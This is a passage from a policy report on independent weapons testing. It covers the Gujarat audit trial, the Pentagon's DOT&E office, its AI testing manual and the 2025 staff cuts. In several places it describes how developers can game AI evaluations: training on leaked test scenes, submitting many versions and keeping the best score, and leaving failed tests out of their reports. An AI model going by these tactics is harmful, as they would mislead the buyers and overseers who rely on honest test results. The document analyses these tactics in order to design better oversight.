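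The rechecks may be the hardest part to sustain. The blogger gulzar05 (2017), in *The plumbing of third party audits*, argued that they worked because enthusiastic research staff supervised them, and that a weak public agency couldn't run two layers of audits. Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors, a problem that a two-year trial might not reveal.

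South Korea has let its financial regulator assign auditors to problem companies since 1991, according to *The PCAOB as Third Party Payer* (2019). Such arrangements are rare. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor.

### From chimneys to weapons trials

The trial's findings apply only partly to defense. Gujarat's regulator had no obvious stake in whether a particular plant passed, but a program office often wants its weapon to pass, as the Army did with the Sergeant York. Having that office pay the tester would leave much of the conflict of interest in place, as with Nichols's review of TRW's software. The tester's money and assignments would have to come from outside the program. The closest existing arrangement is DOT&E, which is separate from the officials who buy weapons.

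Pollution readings are also much cheaper to recheck than missile tests. Collecting and analyzing the samples for an entire audit cost around $400, whereas the 1997 missile-defense flight cost $100 million. The Pentagon couldn't have repeated one in five such flights, but it could have paid independent engineers to repeat the analysis from the raw recordings. That would have caught a biased choice of data, though not a badly designed flight.

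Gujarat's auditors also took many readings, which makes occasional rechecks a strong deterrent. If 20 percent of readings are rechecked and a recheck always exposes a false one, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only an 11 percent chance of escaping detection, compared with 64 percent for a developer who falsifies two trials under the same recheck rate. Even so, with the $20 million penalty from the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of detection would deter the imaginary drone company from deceiving the Army about two failures, unless a production order were also at stake.

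Random assignment works well when any auditor can do the job. Gujarat's auditors used standard instruments and procedures, while a weapons tester may need a security clearance, months of study and help from the developer's engineers. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn about a client. A military buyer could draw testers at random from a small cleared pool and keep them on a program for several years, although the testers might then grow friendly with the developer.

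Proposals for auditing AI companies face the same difficulty. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the Gujarat trial to argue that AI companies ideally shouldn't choose or pay their auditors. It criticizes an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring software company that helped frame the auditors' questions. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that private auditors appointed by a public body may get less access to evidence than the body itself would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) allows clients to pay their auditors, but recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company and disclose indirect conflicts of interest. The Gujarat trial didn't test disclosure, which is easier to arrange than a central pool.

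The remedies fit language models and small drones best. A government office can cheaply ask a model the same questions again, and several qualified experts could grade the answers, as long as the office tests the version the military uses. It can also pick drones at random from delivered batches and fly them. Retesting an autonomous boat is harder, and repeating a missile-defense flight is harder still.

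A buyer also has to act on what the tester finds. An honest outside tester would have given Britain's Ministry of Defence better information about Ajax. But the ministry kept paying after missed milestones, and the Gujarat results suggest that better information alone might not have changed what the company did.

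## The Pentagon's independent test office and its rules for AI

The reform in Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors. Congress instead let the Army, Navy and Air Force keep their own test agencies, which still run most operational tests, but gave an outside civilian director, the head of DOT&E, a say in how they test.

### What the director can do

Two federal statutes, 10 U.S.C. 139 and 4171, set out the director's main powers. The director can give an opinion directly to the Secretary of Defense without clearing it with anyone, and can see any Pentagon record the job requires. This access doesn't automatically cover records that only a company holds, such as logs of failed flights.

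Operational testing of a major weapon program can't begin until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor reports every finding but gains an advantage by designing the investigation. The approval requirement weakens that advantage for a military service. A service that wants to test a drone only in clear weather has to convince the director, who isn't judged on the drone's schedule.

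After the test, the director must send a report to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees before the final decision on full production. The committees must receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments. This rule makes it much harder for officials to soften bad news, as British officials did at several levels before news about Ajax reached ministers.

Section 4171 also bars a contractor's employees from helping to conduct a major program's operational tests. A company that worked on the weapon also can't help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. These limits would probably stop a company from processing the raw recordings of a required operational test, as Ford Aerospace did in a 1984 test of the Sergeant York.

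For a tank, the exception for employees with a role in combat might cover a few mechanics. The exception could matter more for AI if company engineers keep the software running in the field. An engineer who would retune a drone's software between missions in wartime could arguably do the same during the test. The test would then be realistic, but its results would partly reflect the engineer's work.

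In 1986 Congress expanded DOT&E's role to include overseeing live-fire testing, which checks whether a combat-ready vehicle and its crew survive real weapons. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

### What the director can't do

The director can't block a purchase. The Secretary can buy a weapon even if the director reports that it is ineffective. The director's closest thing to a veto is refusing to approve a test plan, which delays the test and therefore the production decision. The services can still buy early production units during the delay.

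The director also has no part in milestone payments or award fees and can't fine a company for a misleading report. If a company omits two failures from the evidence it submits for a $4 million milestone payment, DOT&E may never see the claim.

The strictest rules cover only major programs, those above a spending threshold, so they miss many prototype agreements. The office's director can add smaller programs to an oversight list.

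### What developers must hand over

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, written by DOT&E, sets out how to conduct operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and applies to programs on any of the Pentagon's standard purchasing pathways, including the fast ones, and to unusual programs such as missile defense. Its procedures don't mention prototype agreements.

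The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, such as pictures that people have marked "tank" or "no tank." It excludes generative AI, such as the language models the Pentagon bought in 2025, and it excludes reinforcement learning until test methods for it mature. If a drone learned to recognize tanks from labeled pictures but learned to steer by reinforcement learning, the manual would cover only part of its software.

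Most of the duties fall on the program manager. With the developer, the manager must make sure that the test team gets the datasets, trained models and data rights it needs to evaluate the model. Testers are supposed to help shape the contract so that it gives them access to:

- the data the developer used for training and validation
- the models themselves, including their structure and learned numbers
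- the training methods, including the settings the developer chose
- the developer's computing environment
- safety documents and software that imitates the system

The access should be detailed enough "to evaluate developer's model performance results." The test strategy must also include a data card, which explains where the data came from and how people prepared it, and a model card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and scores.

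This is far more than buyers received in most of the earlier cases. Nichols Research, for example, had TRW's code but lacked the reference data it needed to repeat the analysis of the 1997 flight. But a company has to provide only what its contract requires. If the program office signs the contract before involving the testers, the company can refuse to hand over its model or charge extra for it.

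The manual's rules are weaker for earlier tests. Test plans must relate changes in a system's performance to prior testing, and testers must document unexpected behavior. But the manual doesn't require developers to supply a complete log of their own tests, including the failed ones, so they could still report results selectively.

### Keeping the test data secret

The manual divides data into four sets:

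| Dataset | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer, and testers if the contract provides access | Teaches the model, and never serves as evidence of operational performance |
| Validation | Developer, and testers if the contract provides access | Shows how well the model is learning, so the developer can adjust its settings |
| Test | Developer and testers | Lets both sides check the finished model in the same way |
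| Independent test | Testers only | Shows how the model handles realistic conditions it has not seen |

The independent set is a strong defense against tuning to the test. It can't share any examples with the other three sets. Testers base it on existing war-planning scenarios and include faulty inputs and conditions missing from the training data. It should also grow over time.

The weak point is the "trusted agent" that helps build and maintain the test datasets. Under the manual, the program manager sets up this agent together with the test organizations, so an official responsible for cost and schedule helps choose who protects the test data. The manual is also inconsistent about access. Developers and testers share the "test datasets" in one passage, but testers must withhold them in another. The second passage presumably means the independent set, but a contractor's lawyer might read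 it differently.

### One drone under the manual

Suppose the imaginary drone company has 50,000 labeled pictures from three desert ranges. It trains its software on 40,000, uses 5,000 for validation and puts the other 5,000 in the shared test set. The software finds 95 percent of the armored vehicles in the test set, and the Army's testers get the same result when they run the software on it themselves.

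They then try 1,000 scenes that the company has never seen. Of these, 400 contain one vehicle each, half in familiar desert conditions and half in snow, in fog or under camouflage nets. The other 600 contain tractors, decoys, burned-out hulks or nothing.

The software finds 188 of the 200 vehicles in familiar conditions, or 94 percent, but only 124 of the 200 in new conditions, or 62 percent. Its overall recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, is therefore 78 percent. It also wrongly flags 78 of the 600 scenes without a vehicle, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 80 percent.

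The result in familiar conditions confirms that the company reported its 95 percent honestly, but the figure was for desert pictures. If the software had found only 75 percent of the vehicles in familiar conditions, the testers would have had reason to doubt the figure. For instance, the training data might have included pictures from the shared test set.

The company now sends an update that is meant to fix the problem with fog and snow:

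| Vehicles found | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions (200 vehicles) | 188 (94%) | 176 (88%) |
| New conditions (200 vehicles) | 124 (62%) | 160 (80%) |
| All conditions (400 vehicles) | 312 (78%) | 336 (84%) |

The overall score improves, but the drone now performs worse in the desert, by slightly more than chance would usually explain. The retesting rules determine whether anyone notices. The manual requires the program manager to set criteria for new tests after soldiers receive the system, and to monitor changes in its design or surroundings. Test plans must record when and how often the developer retrains the model and include regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work.

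The manual doesn't set the criteria, though. If the manager orders new tests only when overall recall falls, this update won't be retested. It would be retested under a rule that requires new tests when recall drops five points in any one condition.

Repeated testing also makes a secret dataset less reliable. If the testers tell the company which scenes its software failed, the company can use those scenes as training material. Even if they share only the overall score, the company can submit ten versions and keep the best, as developers did on Chatbot Arena. If the ten are equally good and their errors are unrelated, luck will raise the best score by about three points on average. Both problems support the manual's instruction to keep adding to the set.

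### When to count the contractor's flights

The manual requires testing the complete system as well as the model, including whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. So the Army's soldiers fly the drone 20 times, and it finds its target on 14 flights. The company has already reported 57 successes in 60 flights on its own range.

Under the manual, testers should "maximize the use of all relevant data," including contractor tests. Using those tests saves money and can fill gaps that a short government trial leaves. But combining the two sets of flights gives 71 successes in 80, or 89 percent, when the soldiers' success rate was 70 percent. If the drone were equally likely to succeed in both settings, a gap this large between the two sets' success rates would occur by chance less than one time in 100.

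The testers should therefore find out why the results differ before they combine them. The company may have flown in easier weather, used better pilots, run a different software version or left out failures. The testers could also repeat a random sample of the company's flights, much as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, and count the rest only if the results match. The manual requires formal checks of simulations before testers rely on them, but it has no comparable procedure for deciding when to trust a contractor's flight results.

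### Advice for the earlier stages

Developmental testing has its own document, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). A Pentagon research and engineering office published it that September, mainly for independent government test teams. The guidebook, in its own words, "is not a directive," so a program office can ignore its advice without breaking a rule.

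The guidebook gives several reasons why testing these systems is hard. Requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. Nobody knows how "black box" components will perform in situations that testers haven't tried. When no operator is in continuous control, much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

It recommends testing continuously during development, having people try to make the system fail, and testing again after the buyer accepts it. It also recommends cognitive instrumentation, which records what the software perceived and decided. Such recordings might have helped investigators explain the Navy's boat collision in 2025.

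The guidebook covers military systems that act physically in the world and excludes business software and decision aids that do not. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports therefore falls outside both documents. The manual makes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which also bought the language models, responsible for general guidance on testing AI.

### From 126 posts to 30

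On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. The office had filled 106 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, 2026, examines what happened next. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 posts, but unevenly:

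| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May 2025 column adds up to only 89 posts, and some of the other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one covered networks, space and missile defense, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Since AI is an emerging technology, the cuts may have removed some of the people best able to update the AI manual.

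The number of programs on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary, so the staff cuts don't explain every removal.

The office had about 2.1 programs for each authorized civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026, close to its ratio of four in the late 1980s. Modern weapons contain far more software, so the comparison makes the present office look better staffed than it is, but it still suggests that 45 people can do some useful work.

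They can't easily do it without data. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, had been managing the Pentagon's raw test data under that contract. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to the data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace for classified programs.

The loss of senior posts may have weakened the office in a less visible way. Its deputy directors used to hold roughly the same rank as two-star generals, which helped them in arguments with the services. Lower-ranking staff took over those jobs on top of their own work. The current director told GAO he was working to create more senior supervisory posts for them.

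### Fifteen of about 110 rapid programs

The gap is widest in the Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition, a pathway for building prototypes and fielding weapons quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110. The law doesn't explicitly place the pathway under DOT&E's oversight.

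DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that the services might use rapid pathways to avoid operational and live-fire testing. They did not accuse any particular program of doing so. A service can have good reasons to choose a rapid pathway, such as an urgent threat. But a program office that expects bad test results can also choose one, and light oversight makes that more attractive.

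The action officers also reported that they had more programs than before, or programs outside their expertise, and that they were especially short of knowledge about electronic warfare. Officers said this raised the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. The shortage of electronic warfare knowledge could hurt the testing of drones under jamming.

GAO found a risk that weapons could reach troops with hidden faults, but it confirmed no cases. Much of its evidence on this point came from staff who had just lost most of their colleagues and had an interest in showing that the cuts did harm. Still, the lack of a confirmed case isn't very reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will also find fewer faults.

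### The Pentagon's reasons and the Golden Dome report

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The changes would save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. That November, when he announced his overhaul of weapons buying, he made the broader argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A soldier without a drone is also in danger, and waiting for better test results can prolong that danger.

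The argument about redundancy has some merit. The services still run their own operational tests, and GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But the services also want their weapons to pass, so a second opinion is useful when it differs from theirs, as it did over the Sergeant York.

In a letter dated August 12, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cuts "costly and reckless" and asked for the analysis behind the decision and the estimate of savings (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Defense News that cutting the office would cost more than it saved. $300 million is 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon had proposed for 2027.

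In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cited sources who said the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome had at least partly triggered Hegseth's decision. Golden Dome is President Trump's planned shield against missile attack, and officials put its cost at about $175 billion. Murphy expects its space-based interceptors to do badly in realistic tests.

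The report is unconfirmed. If true, it would be an example of a buyer removing a tester who might report bad results, but the staffing evidence is mixed. The office abolished its directorate for space and missile defense, then set up a new space and strategic warfare area that by January 2026 had as many posts as any other part of the office. If the Pentagon meant to leave Golden Dome without a tester, it did not keep to that plan.

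### Twenty-five years of reports

The office's annual reports were one of the few places where outsiders could compare a company's claims with independent results. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of these reports on July 30, 2026. OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026) says Director Amy Henninger led the removal.

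Defense officials argued that adversaries could use AI to combine the unclassified reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible for future reports, but it is a weaker reason to hide old ones, which any foreign government has had years to copy. POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on August 17, though without links to them, and posted its own copies. By the end of August, Defense News reported that readers needed a Pentagon identity card to see the collection.

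The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no special handling, and POGO argues that the removal appears illegal. The dispute over access began before Hegseth took office. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) describes the office preparing a controlled version of that year's report and deciding what to clear for the public.

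### Where the office stands in December 2026

Congress has backed the office, but mostly in nonbinding language. In a nonbinding statement accompanying an $839 billion defense spending measure, lawmakers praised the office's role in preventing "catastrophic failure" and named Golden Dome as a program it should help keep safe and effective, Capaccio reported for Bloomberg News. Lawmakers also told DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, and by May 2026 it had missed that deadline. A binding provision in the 2026 defense law requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job.

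The 2027 defense bill could go further. The House version has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. The House passed that version 216 to 212 in July, and in September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, according to POGO.

The Senate committee's bill could move testing of autonomous systems in the opposite direction. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary of the bill, describes a possible new robotics command whose commander would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The commander could also buy limited prototype equipment for up to $20 million per contract. If the summary is accurate, the same officer could buy a prototype and then evaluate it, though DOT&E might still review the results.

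The office's last published staffing count, from January 2026, was 45 posts, so the number of people overseeing testing in December is uncertain. In June the office was still analyzing its workload.

### Does independent testing come too late?

Program managers have long complained that operational testing slows them down. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes an earlier attempt by Congress to examine anyone who could delay a purchase, starting with DOT&E. J. Michael Gilmore, DOT&E's director at the time, replied that testers couldn't sacrifice rigor to save time and money.

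The stronger version of the complaint is that operational testing happens too late. It traditionally comes near the end of development, after the contractor has settled the design and begun early production. If soldiers discover in the sixth of ten monthly batches that the hypothetical drone can't see through fog, the Army already has 300 drones to repair. That gives the official who must decide what to do strong reasons to call the fault minor.

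GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) accepts part of this criticism, finding that reactive testing does little to deliver weapons faster. Programs often blame delays on problems found in testing, but according to GAO, those problems usually begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests.

GAO proposes bringing testers in at the start, when officials are deciding how to buy the weapon. Testers would then work in repeated cycles, get regular feedback from users and have access to the contractor's digital twin, a virtual copy of the system. GAO compared these practices with Pentagon policies and the documents of eight weapon programs. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of the practices, but those for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

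GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them. Carrying them out also takes staff, and an office with 45 posts can't join the early planning of many programs while it oversees the final tests of others.

### Early involvement and independence

A tester who spends three years helping a program may find it hard to fail the system. The tester knows the engineers, understands their explanations for its faults and may have suggested a sensor that doesn't work. Scientific societies raised a similar concern about the "insiders" who reviewed TRW's software. Sharing tests with the developers is also a problem because it shows them what the operational testers look for. If evidence from shared tests replaces part of the final trial, as GAO expects it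 sometimes can, less of the verdict depends on testing the developers didn't influence.

Keeping testers away also causes problems, as the Army found with its hands-off policy toward the Sergeant York contractors. Late involvement may be worse for AI, because testers who miss the contract negotiations may never get the training data or the model. Neither GAO report measures whether testers who join early write less critical reports, so the size of that risk is unknown.

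The independence of the final verdict depends partly on what testers do early. Asking for flight logs, insisting on measurable requirements, and building a secret dataset all help, but choosing the sensor or helping to set the schedule gives testers a stake in the outcome. Federal law similarly lets the director advise on developmental testing but not take responsibility for it. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* found proposals to combine developmental and operational testing in submissions around Henninger's nomination hearing. Those proposals could make the distinction between advice and responsibility less clear.

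The services could also have some testers advise the program from the beginning and others, who have never worked with the developer, score the final trial. The scorers would know less about the system, but they could use the data their colleagues had collected.

Who supervises the testers probably matters more than when they join a program. A tester who joins a drone program in its first month risks much more by reporting unpopular findings if their supervisor is a portfolio executive paid partly for speed, as the Pentagon's 2025 reforms intend, than if they work for DOT&E.
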